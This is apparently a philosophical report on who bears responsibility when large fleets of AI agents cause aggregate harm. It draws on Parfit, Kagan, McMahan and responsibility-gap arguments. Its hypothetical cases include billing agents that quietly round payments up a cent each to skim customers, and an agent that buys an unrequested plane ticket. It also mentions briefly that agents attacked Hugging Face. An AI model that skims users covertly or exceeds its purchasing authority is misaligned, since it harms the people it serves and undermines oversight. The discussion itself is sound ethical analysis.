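# Developer and operator responsibility for the aggregate harms of AI agent fleets

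## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, without a person approving each step. A company can run thousands or millions of agents at once, and a fleet that large can cause a kind of harm that used to require many people. Each agent takes so little from people that no one could reasonably complain, but together the agents take a great deal. Who is responsible for the total harm is a question in both moral philosophy and law. The hardest part is whether the people who design and run the fleet have *done* the harm themselves or have only failed to prevent it.

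Suppose a company runs a million billing agents. Each agent settles a hundred small payments a day and rounds every payment up by one cent in the company's favour. The fleet collects an extra $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. If the money comes from 100 million customers who each make one payment a day, each loses $3.65 a year.

No agent in this fleet has noticeably harmed anyone. Each rounding is an imperceptible contribution, meaning an act that adds to the cause of a harm without making anyone noticeably worse off by itself. Nor is it clear that an agent could be responsible for a harm if it did cause one. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, assume that AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do, or legal responsibility, because no legal system counts them as persons. That leaves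 the company, but its managers can reply that they took nothing from anybody and that no piece of the software that did the taking took enough to matter, even though the customers are $365 million poorer.

### Agents, fleets and the people behind them

Definitions of "agent" differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required four properties: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, the ability to change things in the world through software tools, and enough generality to cope with new tasks. The billing agents would probably fail the generality test because they do one narrow job. The definition above leaves out generality because a narrow agent can take cents as well as a versatile one can. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws a distinction that matters more for responsibility, between a language model,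 which produces content on request, and an agent, which acts on the user's behalf. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only when a person follows it, whereas an agent may do harm without a person acting in between.

A fleet is a set of many agents that run at once on the same model or under the same instructions, whether or not they communicate. Agents in a fleet therefore share dispositions. A disposition is what a system will do whenever a given situation arises. An agent with a disposition to round bills up, for example, performs a separate act each time it rounds up a customer's bill. Agents at different companies can share dispositions too. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. So a customer who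 loses a cent may not know that an agent took it or that a million other agents follow the same rule.

An agent involves three human parties. The developer trains or designs the model or the agent, which fixes its dispositions. The operator puts agents to work and sets their number, tasks and permissions. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its goal. One firm can hold more than one of these roles. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a scheduling assistant. OpenAI trained the underlying model, GPT-4, which makes it the developer. OpenAI also serves the model and connects it to tools, while another company builds the app, writes its standing instructions and supplies the template for the invitations. The two companies share the operator's role, so OpenAI is both developer and operator.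 The customer who asks for a meeting on Tuesday is the user. If the app company trains the model further on its own data, it may become a developer too.

The people who lose money to the billing fleet are third parties. They hold none of these roles and never agreed to deal with an agent.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as one who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, and is the closest legal term for this report's "operator". In EU usage, "operator" has a wider sense, and the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, lists both providers and deployers under it.

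### Three forms of aggregate harm

Aggregate harm is harm that many acts do together, whatever each does alone. Philosophers have mostly studied cases in which many people perform the acts. *Being implicated*, a paper on when guilt and indignation are fitting, gives the example of a man pinned under a fallen beam in his collapsed house. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him and walk on. Any two of them could have lifted the beam together, but one alone could have done nothing. The man dies, and it is not true of any one passer-by that he died because *that* person walked on. Still, each passer-by is a fitting target of indignation for ignoring his cries. In the billing fleet, individual acts contribute to the harm in the same way, but they are performed by a rounding routine, which is not a sensible target of indignation.

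The total alone does not settle how bad an aggregate harm is. The same $365 million can fall on people in quite different ways.

The harm can fall repeatedly on the same people. If all the payments come from 10,000 shopkeepers, each shopkeeper loses $36,500 a year through 3.65 million roundings. Each has strong grounds to complain about the annual loss, even though no single rounding is worth a complaint.

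It can also spread over many people, as in the original example, where each of 100 million customers loses $3.65. Here nobody has a serious complaint even about their total loss. Someone who thinks that a harm must be a serious harm *to* somebody may doubt that there is one here, and will at most call the scheme dishonest or unfair. Someone who adds losses across people will see little or no difference from the shopkeepers' case. Any difference would come from the fact that a dollar matters more to a person who has already lost thousands.

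Aggregate harm can also take the form of large losses to a few people. Suppose the agents round nothing, but each payment has a one-in-ten-million chance of leaving a false default in the customer's credit file, and such an entry costs the customer $100,000 over the years in more expensive loans. The expected loss per payment is still one cent. Over a year's 36.5 billion payments, about 3,650 people lose the full $100,000. If errors from other sources already do the same to 20,000 people a year, the total rises to about 23,650. If the files do not show where an entry came from, nobody can tell which of those people the fleet harmed, so the 3,650 have serious complaints that they cannot prove. They are statistical victims, meaning people whom the fleet has harmed but no one can identify, because the harm shows only in totals.

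### Doing harm, allowing it and withdrawing aid

Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill onto a walker does harm, while someone who watches a swimmer drown without throwing a life preserver allows it. In commonsense morality, doing harm takes much more to justify than allowing it, and almost all non-consequentialist philosophers agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, disagree. James Rachels argued their side with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who came to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jones hardly seems better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to *justify* conduct, and that an unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing. If Quinn is right,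 a company does not clear itself merely by showing that it only allowed a loss.

Withdrawing aid means ending help that one was giving. In Jeff McMahan's example, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save the lives of distant villagers, and he phones to stop the payment. He seems only to let the villagers die. But an enemy who whips away the net that a firefighter has placed under a falling man seems to kill him, although the enemy too has only removed a protection. On McMahan's account, removing a protection counts as allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and if it either needs that person's continuing support or has not yet begun to work. Some philosophers instead class all removals of protection as doing harm, some class them all as allowing it, and some put them in a category of their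 own.

A billing agent can do harm, allow harm, or withdraw aid. If it rounds up a bill, it takes money that belongs to the customer. If it detects that a customer is about to pay a forged invoice from someone else and sends no warning, it allows a loss that the company could have prevented. If it ends a discount that the company granted out of goodwill, the company withdraws aid that was its own to give.

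A further question is whether the company itself does what its agents do. Quinn thought that a person can kill without moving. In his example, a passenger could stop a train before it runs over someone but lets it continue because he wants to reach his destination; the train then acts as his agent. By this reasoning, a company that leaves its billing agents running because it wants the cents does harm, even on a day when no employee does anything. An honest mistake that the company discovers late is harder to classify. Nathan Hanna discusses someone who put poison in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Failing to warn the victim seems worse than merely allowing a death, but different from a new act of killing. Fiona Woollard, writing about designers and users of machines, argues that the answer depends partly on norms and conventions that society has not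 yet established.

### Blame, compensation and prevention

People who call a company responsible may mean that it deserves blame, that it owes compensation, or that it has a duty to prevent further harm. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not the others. A manager who joins the billing company today deserves no blame for the cents it overcharged last year and owes nobody a refund out of her own pocket, but if she takes charge of the fleet, she has a duty to stop the rounding.

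Blame has the strictest conditions. According to Porter and colleagues, an outcome is morally attributable to someone if they were a cause of it, could in practice have chosen not to be (control), and were not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the result (knowledge). They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another.

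The causal condition is easy to meet in aggregate cases, and the real disputes are about control and knowledge. Suppose a shop fails once it has lost $10,000, or a million cents, and the fleet takes 3.65 million cents from it through one-cent roundings. The shop would still fail if any one rounding were removed, so no single rounding made the difference. Porter and colleagues use another test, known as NESS, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any million of the roundings are just enough to close the shop, and would fall short if one were removed. Every rounding belongs to some such set, so every rounding is a cause. The decision to run the fleet is more obviously a cause as well.

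Compensation depends less on fault. Negligence, the most common ground for such claims in English-speaking legal systems, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and the duty was meant to prevent. Strict liability for defective products does not require proof of carelessness. Shavit and colleagues want "at least one human entity" (which may be a company) to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that somebody always has a reason to take precautions. That rule works better for a shopkeeper who has been ruined than for a customer who has lost $3.65 and will never file a claim.

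The duty to prevent concerns future harm, and it applies even if no one has been found to blame for past harm. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposes that after a failure an organisation should assign specific people to monitor its structure and make or recommend any necessary changes. If the failure recurs, it is then clear whom to blame, even if many others contributed to it.

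### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, made that proposal in answer to a difficulty he had described more than thirty years earlier. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) pointed out that many officials contribute in many ways to each decision of a modern state, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. This is called the problem of many hands, and it also arises with AI agents. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the operator could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the power to spend, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

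Thompson accepts that organisations can bear some responsibility, but he objects to blaming only the organisation as a whole, because then either all members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each of them did. He also narrows the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen which subordinate would skip which procedure, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them. He concedes that the harm can still exceed the total of everyone's fair share of blame.

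A responsibility gap differs from the problem of many hands in that it leaves no candidates for blame, rather than too many. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer for one that does not. He argued that this rule fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither party can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen or prevented this, and nobody else had enough control over the elevator to be responsible for it.

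Matthias's argument is about particular acts, so it has less force against a fleet. He allows in a note that the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such elevators without proper warning. The billing company cannot predict which credit file its agents will damage next, but if the errors are independent, it can predict that the year's total will fall within about 120 of 3,650 in nineteen years out of twenty. Agents that share a model may also share errors, which would make the total vary more, but it would still be foreseeable, at least to a company that had measured the error rate or could have done so.

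Seven cases change the billing example one feature at a time. Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, who each add imperceptibly to their victims' pain, are moral agents, unlike the billing agents, and putting one person behind them all tests whether the harm is that person's doing. In a fleet of driverless cars, programmers choose dispositions in advance, before any particular victims can be identified. AI crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages for AI companies, load websites that everyone shares, so several operators cause the harm together. Screening software that favours machine-written applications costs people opportunities, and perhaps nobody chose that preference. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, raise doubts about the operator's control, and so about the arguments for and against responsibility gaps. The case of laws and contracts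 keeps the facts the same and changes the rule, since laws and contracts can make a party pay whether or not it deserves blame. The hypothetical case changes who gains. Its agents move resources from people to digital minds, which are AI systems that have, or are supposed to have, interests that matter morally. Some of these may be super-beneficiaries, which get far more well-being from a given resource than a human does.

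## Parfit's harmless torturers, with one person behind them all

The best-known case of harm by imperceptible contributions comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the version used in McMahan's *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021), a thousand torturers each press a button that gives a different victim a thousand electric shocks at once for eight hours. Nobody could feel a single shock, but a thousand together are agony. The torturers then rewire their buttons so that each button sends one shock to each of the thousand victims. Each torturer now contributes a thousandth of each victim's pain. When all thousand press at the same moment, the victims feel exactly what they felt before. Yet if any one torturer had stayed at home, each victim would have received 999 shocks instead of 1,000 and could not have told the difference.

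Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as the ordinary ones, but it is hard to say why. Each of them can argue that one press makes no difference to the outcome, so the outcome gives nobody a reason not to press. Gunnemyr (2021) calls this the inefficacy argument in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*.

This argument is harder to use for a company that runs a million billing agents, because the agents are not moral agents and a single company sends all of them. Most of the difficulty in Parfit's case comes from having a thousand different people press the buttons, and it largely disappears when one person is behind them all.

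### Unnoticed pain and sets of acts

Parfit gave two explanations of why the harmless torturers act wrongly. He believed that pain can get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. If so, a torturer who adds a thousandth of an agony to each of a thousand people imposes as much suffering as one who inflicts the whole agony on one person. Many people find unnoticed pain hard to believe in, so Parfit also offered a principle, C7, that doesn't depend on it. Under C7, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He supported this with a simpler case, in which two snipers shoot the same man through the heart at the same instant and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made the difference between life and death, but it would be very odd to conclude that neither sniper did anything wrong.

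The two explanations lead to different verdicts on a man who, acting alone, gives one imperceptible shock to each of a thousand people already in pain from natural causes. The appeal to unnoticed pain implies that he acts wrongly, but C7 does not, because nobody else's acts combine with his. According to McMahan, Parfit advised relying on C7 in the first printing, since many readers would think this man innocent. In a later printing, Parfit asked how it could matter whether the man produces the bad effects jointly with other people or with Nature, and said that he preferred to appeal to the effects of single acts.

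Parfit's principle also doesn't settle which acts belong to the set that together causes harm, a problem Nefsky raises in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A torturer can say that his button press makes no difference, so it is not among the acts that together make a difference. Parfit tried to solve this with further principles about membership, but later admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to condemn.

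### Four claims that cannot all be true

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, shows exactly where the trouble lies. He simplifies the case to one victim and a large number of torturers, each of whom presses once, and together they raise the voltage of the shock from 0 to 1,000 volts. He then separates the *impact* of the presses, which is the voltage, from the *harm*, which is the pain. Four claims about such a case look plausible:

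- **Direct Act Consequences:** whether an act is wrong depends only on the consequences of that act, with everyone else's acts held fixed.
- **Experienced Harm:** an act is wrong only if its consequences, or its expected consequences, include harm that somebody experiences.
- **No Stepwise Harm:** there are situations in which all the acts together cause experienced harm and every single act raises the impact a little, but no single act, however many others there are, changes what the victim experiences.
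- **Contribution is Wrong:** any act that adds to the impact is wrong.

Each torturer's press raises the voltage but, by No Stepwise Harm, doesn't change the victim's experience. By Direct Act Consequences, nothing else about the situation counts, including what the other torturers do. Since nobody experiences any harm from her press, Experienced Harm implies that it is not wrong. But her press added to the voltage, so Contribution is Wrong implies that it is wrong, and at least one of these claims must be false.

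No Stepwise Harm may look like the claim to reject, but its apparent contradiction depends on assuming that "feels the same as" is transitive. This means that whenever A feels the same as B and B the same as C, A also feels the same as C. On that assumption, if 0 presses feel the same as 1, 1 the same as 2, and so on up to 1,000, then 0 must feel the same as 1,000. Spiekermann argues that perception need not work like this. A row of colour patches can run from green to orange although nobody can tell any patch from its neighbour. If pain is similar, a victim can be unable to distinguish any two neighbouring voltages and still know that 1,000 volts hurt.

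Parfit gives up Direct Act Consequences when he appeals to C7, and Experienced Harm when he appeals to unnoticed pain. Jonathan Glover also gives up Experienced Harm, holding that if it takes a hundred acts to produce a detectable harm, each act has caused a hundredth of it. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore revise both Experienced Harm and No Stepwise Harm. They suggest that a subject to whom two neighbouring voltages feel alike side by side may be able to tell them apart after comparing each many times with very different voltages. Hardly anyone wants to reject Contribution is Wrong outright, though Frank Jackson comes close when he says that neither of the two snipers' shots was wrong, because neither was necessary for the death.

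Spiekermann himself revises Direct Act Consequences. Suppose the victim never notices one extra press but always notices two. Each press then belongs to many pairs that would be felt. A torturer contributes to expected harm if there is some chance that the other press in such a pair will happen and some chance that it will not. This resembles the NESS test, by which every rounding was a cause of the shop's failure, but Spiekermann adds that some other choice must still be undecided. If 999 torturers have already pressed irrevocably, the last one's press cannot combine with any choice still to be made, so he thinks she may press. He compares her to a man who pours a pint of water into a flood whose size is already settled. He therefore also weakens Contribution is Wrong.

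Parfit holds that the last torturer may not press the button, and McMahan's view implies the same. Disagreement over this case matters for machines because a program may fix in advance what every other machine will do.

### Kagan's thresholds

Some harms that look gradual come in jumps. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers' purchases have no effect on any chicken, but one purchase in 25 sends another 25 birds through a factory farm. A customer who does not know how many have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens, so the expected harm of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken.

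In general, if every T-th act triggers a harm H, and the person acting has no idea where the count stands, the expected harm of each act is

(1/T) × H = H/T.

Kagan adds the correction that a purchase's effect depends on the day's total, not the customer's place in the queue. On a day when 67 people buy chickens, even the fiftieth buyer makes no difference, because the butcher would have ordered two crates without her. A purchase makes a difference only if the total is an exact multiple of 25. But if all totals are equally likely, the chance of that is still 1 in 25, so the formula still holds.

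It fails for a customer who knows more. If she learns that exactly 66 others will buy a chicken today, her own purchase does no expected harm, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to it (leaving aside any influence on other people). The formula can also mislead when the system has slack. A shop that routinely throws away unsold birds might not react to one purchase in 25, or even one in 2,500. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this whole style of reply, which Kagan, Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Parfit have all given.

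Unlike the butcher example, the torture machine has no obvious threshold at which one more act triggers a large harm. If no single press ever makes a difference that matters, the expected harm of a press is zero. Kagan therefore makes a bolder claim, that it is impossible for many presses to cause pain together when no single press makes a difference. To prove it, he imagines asking the victim after each press whether he is in pain. The victim answers "no" before the first press and "yes" after the thousandth, so his answer must change at some press. If he felt exactly the same before and after that press, he would have given the same answer both times, so at least one press makes a difference he can feel. Every torturer has some chance of making that press, so the expected harm of each press is above zero.

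In 2011, Nefsky objected that the victim's answer about whether he is in pain can change between two neighbouring states that feel the same to him. Spiekermann reports and defends this objection. After each press, the victim could be asked whether this feels just like the last step and whether he is in pain. At one step he might answer "yes" and "no", and at the next "yes" and "yes". He has not made a mistake, because he can notice that he is now in pain without feeling any difference from the step before. Kagan proves that the victim's *report* must change at some step, and infers from this that what the victim *feels* changes too.

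Kagan could answer that reports are what matter, and that each press does some expected harm because it might change the report. But he would then be replacing Experienced Harm, not showing that No Stepwise Harm is false. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) gives another reply to Nefsky, that philosophers always misdescribe cases in which acts supposedly make no difference. Either many of the acts each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and the expected result is much the same. That may well be true of real cases, but Kagan claimed that the torturers' case *could not* exist. One coherent description of it refutes him, and the victim's two answers seem coherent.

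### Shrader-Frechette's objections to Parfit

Another objection is that philosophers have put too much weight on what victims can feel. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with Parfit that people must not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of victims, but objects to how he reaches that conclusion. In her view, he relies on idealised examples and assumes that everyone knows which acts belong together and what they cause. She also objects that he asks only whether an act causes harm, leaving out risk, and that he treats pain as if it stood for harm in general.

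The assumption about which acts belong together is the most damaging in practice. If an act is wrong only as one of a set, the person who did it can deny that the rest of the set ever occurred. Shrader-Frechette's example is American nuclear testing, which exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of these men or their survivors later claimed that radiation had caused injury or death, but by her account courts had awarded benefits to only ten, because the claimants could not prove that all the exposures needed for the damage had taken place. A victim of many polluters has the same trouble, and so would a customer of many separate firms that each took a cent. A customer of the billing fleet is better placed, because one company sent every agent and its records would show how many payments they rounded up.

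Shrader-Frechette also questions Parfit's defence of unnoticed pain. Parfit wanted to keep "at least as bad as" transitive for pains. If it is, and if sufferers always notice changes in their pain, then a thirsty man who gets slightly more water at each of hundreds of steps, but never feels better than at the step before, is as badly off at the end as at the start. That is absurd, so Parfit concluded that people can be wrong about small changes in their own pain. Shrader-Frechette replies that if even the sufferer can be wrong, nobody understands the relation well enough to say that it is transitive. Her worry seems overstated, since people can be wrong about lengths without making "at least as long as" unclear, although they can check lengths with a ruler and have no similar tool for pain.

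She proposes counting an increase in risk as a harm. A press that the victim cannot feel still moves him closer to the point at which pain begins, so it raises the chance that the next press will hurt. Engineers already treat radiation this way. One standard estimate she cites was 0.0002 cancers per rad, a unit of absorbed dose, whether or not anybody could feel the dose. On this view, each act has its own effect, which instruments can in principle measure, so there is no need to talk about sets of acts.

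The thousandth torturer is a problem for this proposal, because no press follows his and it is unclear what he has made more likely. Her point about pain is stronger, especially when applied to money. Experienced Harm is a natural assumption about electric shocks but a poor one about overcharging, because a customer who has lost a cent is a cent poorer whether or not she notices, and her bill shows it. The billing company can therefore say at most that its agents' roundings had a trivial effect, not that they had none.

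### A fleet crosses the thresholds itself

All these arguments concern one act among many acts by other people. An operator who sends N acts is in another position, and the arithmetic is short. Let b be the number of similar acts that everyone else performs. The number of thresholds that the operator's own acts add is

⌊(b + N)/T⌋ − ⌊b/T⌋,

where the brackets mean "round down". Whatever b is, this always comes to N/T, rounded either down or up. So once N is at least as large as T, the operator triggers the harm at least once, and if N is far above T, it does so about N/T times. The operator does not need to know where the count stands, and nobody needs to speak of a chance of doing harm.

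Suppose each of the 10,000 shopkeepers who lose $36,500 a year cancels one employee's shift for every $100 lost, so that T is 10,000 cents. Someone who took a single cent from a shop would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a worker lose a shift, and philosophers could argue about whether that chance makes the act wrong. The fleet takes 3.65 million cents a year from each shop, so each shop's workers lose 365 shifts a year no matter what anyone else takes. If shopkeepers react less mechanically, the thresholds will be irregular, but this hardly helps the company because N is so far above T.

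The same holds for harms without thresholds. Nefsky's victim cannot distinguish 777 presses from 778, but he can distinguish none from a thousand. Someone who controls all the switches therefore chooses between no pain and agony, while a single torturer decides only whether to add one press. Although Kagan and Nefsky disagree about the single torturer, they have no reason to disagree about the person who controls all the switches.

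This holds only if the acts add up on the same count. When the fleet spreads its roundings over 100 million customers, each loses only 365 cents a year. If each customer incurs a late fee at every 10,000 cents of losses from all sources, most will not reach a fee because of the fleet, and the company again has only a chance, 3.65 per cent, of causing any particular customer a fee. But because it takes that chance with 100 million customers, it can predict that it will cause about 3.65 million late fees a year, if the customers' positions are independent and evenly spread. As with the false entries in credit files, it cannot predict which people will be harmed.

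### One engineer and a thousand machines

Suppose an engineer builds and starts a thousand machines, and each machine gives each of the thousand victims one shock too weak to feel on its own. The engineer says that none of his machines has hurt anyone.

Spiekermann draws on Chrisoula Andreou's point that conduct can be divided into acts in more than one way. A single short pleasure drive may have no perceptible effect on the climate, but it is also part of what the driver does over a year, which does have an effect. We can therefore criticise the year's driving even if we can't fault the single drive. Spiekermann uses this to explain why carbon emissions are a poor example of his problem. He chose the torturers because each presses once and never again, which leaves no larger pattern of any one person's conduct to criticise. The engineer's conduct does have such a pattern, so Andreou's point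 resolves his case. If everyone else's acts are held fixed, as Direct Act Consequences requires, his starting the machines leaves a thousand people in agony who otherwise would not be. His act is wrong by an ordinary standard, and we can say so without giving up any of Spiekermann's four claims.

At first, each of the engineer's machines gives all thousand of its shocks to one victim. He then rewires them so that each machine gives every victim one shock. When a thousand torturers rewire their buttons this way, it becomes hard to say what any of them has done wrong. But the engineer's rewiring changes nothing of moral interest, because he still inflicts the same pain on the same people.

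Having one person behind all the machines removes several other difficulties. Nefsky asked what puts an act in the harmful set, and here an act belongs because that person set the machine going. Kagan objected to dividing a group's results equally among its members, but with only one person there is nothing to divide. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, dividing equally credits each of them with five lives, although any one of them could have left without loss.

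If the engineer starts all the machines with one master switch, he performs a single act, so there are no small acts to combine. Combining is more controversial if he starts one machine each morning for a thousand days and leaves them all running. Each morning he can truthfully think that today's machine will make no difference that anyone can feel. Warren Quinn described a man who does this to himself, accepting one more imperceptible increase in current at each step until his own choices have brought him what is worst for him. Spiekermann calls that a clear failure of rationality. The engineer's reasoning is no better when the current runs through other people, and a company that adds agents to its fleet one at a time reasons in the same way. The case is less clear if a different manager approves each addition, because no individual carries out the whole series and the problem of many hands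 arises again within the company.

Harm has to be counted separately for each victim. McMahan describes a thousand "Inflictors", each of whom gives a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims of her own. (He assumes throughout that the shocks are just perceptible, to set aside the question of whether unnoticed harms exist.) No victim receives more than one shock, so a million people each feel a trivial pain. An Inflictor causes as much total pain as a harmless torturer, but McMahan thinks she does something much less wrong, and that this would be hard to deny even if she had five times as many victims. He concludes that the wrongness of such acts depends on four things: how much harm a person does to each victim, how much she does in total, how much harm each victim suffers from all sources together, and how responsible or culpable the person is. He believes the total has little weight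 unless it consists of serious harms to individuals, or contributions to such harms.

If one engineer is behind all the Inflictors' buttons, their acts can be counted as one very large act, but it still does nobody any serious harm. The two versions of the billing fleet differ in the same way. Added together, the roundings took $36,500 a year from each shopkeeper in one version and $3.65 from each of 100 million customers in the other. The company has the $365 million and can no longer say that no one did enough to matter. But if McMahan is right, it wronged the shopkeepers far more seriously than the customers.

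### If other people press the switches

All this assumes that starting a machine can be an act of harming, which the case of driverless cars gives reason to question. It also assumes that one person both builds and starts the machines. Suppose instead that the engineer builds a thousand machines and gives them to a thousand people, who each switch one on.

The counting argument still measures the difference the engineer made. If he had built nothing, nobody would have received a shock, unless the others could have got such machines elsewhere. So his work had a very perceptible effect, and a consequentialist can condemn it if the engineer could foresee what would happen. But the argument was also supposed to show that the torture was his own act, as it did when he pressed the switch himself. Now the harm passes through other people's choices, and whether he has tortured anyone or only equipped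 those who did depends on those choices.

If the thousand people didn't know what the machines do, and the engineer told them they were switching on heaters, the harm is still his, because he used them as he might have used a timer. If they knew, they are Parfit's harmless torturers again, and the engineer is their supplier. He may be very culpable for that, but he is no longer the only one whose actions caused the victims' agony. Nor can anyone add up the thousand presses and hold the total against the people who made them, because each person pressed only once, and other people's presses are not part of that person's act.

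The old disagreements apply again to those thousand people. Spiekermann would condemn each press made while the others can still decide whether to press, but would permit the last one if 999 machines are running and nobody can stop them. McMahan would condemn the last press too, because the person knowingly adds to the suffering of people already in agony. He also thinks that an agreed plan among the thousand makes no difference, except that it may make each of them more culpable or influence what the others do. In one of his examples, a man learns that 999 people are about to torture a group of victims and secretly adds his own shock. He acts just as wrongly as the others do, even though they don't know he exists.

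Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky discusses, gives joint projects much more weight. He holds that people who intend to do their part in a collective action are each accountable for it. If two friends have a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks, the second friend also owes the gardener some response, though a lesser one. But people who start their machines for private reasons share no project, and Kutz counts what they do as an unstructured harm. Nefsky doubts that even full participation is enough. If a torturer's press could not have made any difference, it is hard to see why belonging to the group would mean that he ought not to have pressed.

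Software can follow either pattern. A developer might sell its billing agent to a million shops, each of which puts one agent to work. At a hundred payments a day, each shop takes $365 a year from its customers. If the developer built in the rounding and the shops never learned of it, they are like the people with the supposed heaters, and the whole $365 million leads back to the developer's one decision about the agent's disposition. If the developer only offered rounding as an option and every shop chose it, each shop has done a small wrong of its own, and the developer has supplied the means. The number of agents, the rounding and the customers' losses are the same in both cases. (Firms that each build their own agents and share no developer at all raise a further problem, which the AI crawlers bring out.)

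### Defence against people who inflict tiny harms

McMahan's main question is what a bystander may do to stop the torturers. He calls a person *liable* to a defensive harm if inflicting it on them to prevent a wrong would not wrong them. He assumes that an ordinary torturer is liable to be killed if nothing else will save the victim. An Inflictor is not liable to be killed, and it would be disproportionate even to make her suffer, all at once, a hundred of the small pains she inflicts.

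The harmless torturers fall between the two cases, and how much a bystander may do to one of them depends on who else can be stopped. If the bystander can stop only one, killing him would relieve each victim of a thousandth of the pain, which McMahan thinks is far too little to justify it. Breaking his fingers or wrists might be proportionate, though McMahan is unsure even of that. If the only choice is between killing all thousand and killing none, he thinks the bystander may kill them all, because their victims are innocent and each torturer could have avoided the situation, without giving anything up, by not pressing the button.

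If the bystander can kill any number of torturers, killing one fewer always seems better, because one more death brings each victim so little relief. Repeated often enough, that reasoning implies that she may not kill anyone, which McMahan rejects. He tentatively proposes that she may kill any number between too few and too many, and that no number in this range is best. Ten is too few to make a worthwhile difference, and perhaps twenty is as well, while 950 is too many because the remaining torturers would then be causing only mild pain. McMahan admits that the range has vague edges and that the choice within it is partly arbitrary, but the only alternatives that avoid this are killing all the torturers or protecting none of the victims.

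Some philosophers have told McMahan that no harmless torturer is ever liable to be killed, because each causes only trivial pains. He answers with a worry Philip Pettit raised about corporations. If the law holds only individuals responsible, people have an incentive to organise so that they achieve something bad together without any of them being fully responsible for it. Ordinary torturers could likewise escape serious defensive harm just by rewiring their buttons so that each causes only trivial pains. Yet McMahan concedes that this sometimes works. If a thousand people share the torture of a single victim, a bystander would have to destroy between 30,000 and 50,000 years of life to save that person from eight hours of agony, and McMahan cannot believe that this would be proportionate.

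An engineer with a thousand machines does not have this protection. Stopping him stops every shock, so the comparison is between one culpable man and all of his victims, whether he has one or many. Either way, he is at least as liable as an ordinary torturer. McMahan thinks a bystander may kill one harmless torturer if that also prevents 99 others from pressing their buttons, even though that torturer is not responsible for what the 99 do. The engineer is responsible for all his machines, so the case against him is stronger.

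Defenders will rarely need to harm the engineer, because they can switch off the machines instead. McMahan holds that nobody is liable to a harm that is morally unnecessary, and that a harm can be unnecessary even if the milder alternative prevents slightly less. If a sharp pinch would prevent 999 of a torturer's thousand small pains, a bystander must pinch him rather than kill him to prevent all thousand. By the same reasoning, someone who can easily shut down 990 of the engineer's machines may not ruin him to stop the last ten.

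## Programming a fleet of driverless cars

Each of the engineer's machines hurt people as soon as he switched it on. A driverless car may run for years without hurting anyone, and whether it ever hurts someone depends on what happens in front of it. A programmer who decides how 100,000 cars will behave when someone steps out too late for a safe stop is writing a rule about people who are not yet in danger. Most of the cars will never need the rule. If ten people die when cars follow it, the programmer will not have been present at any of the deaths and could not have named the victims in advance, so it is unclear whether she has killed anyone.

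One way to judge her rule is to ask what a driver should do in the same situation. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, call the principle behind this test the Reduction to Acts Thesis. It holds that people may program a machine to act a certain way in a situation if and only if an impartial human could permissibly act that way there. If the thesis is true, programming raises no moral questions that driving doesn't already raise, and the size of the fleet has no bearing on which rule is right. Francis and Karhu argue that it is false because a programmer may sometimes set a machine to do what a person in its place may not.

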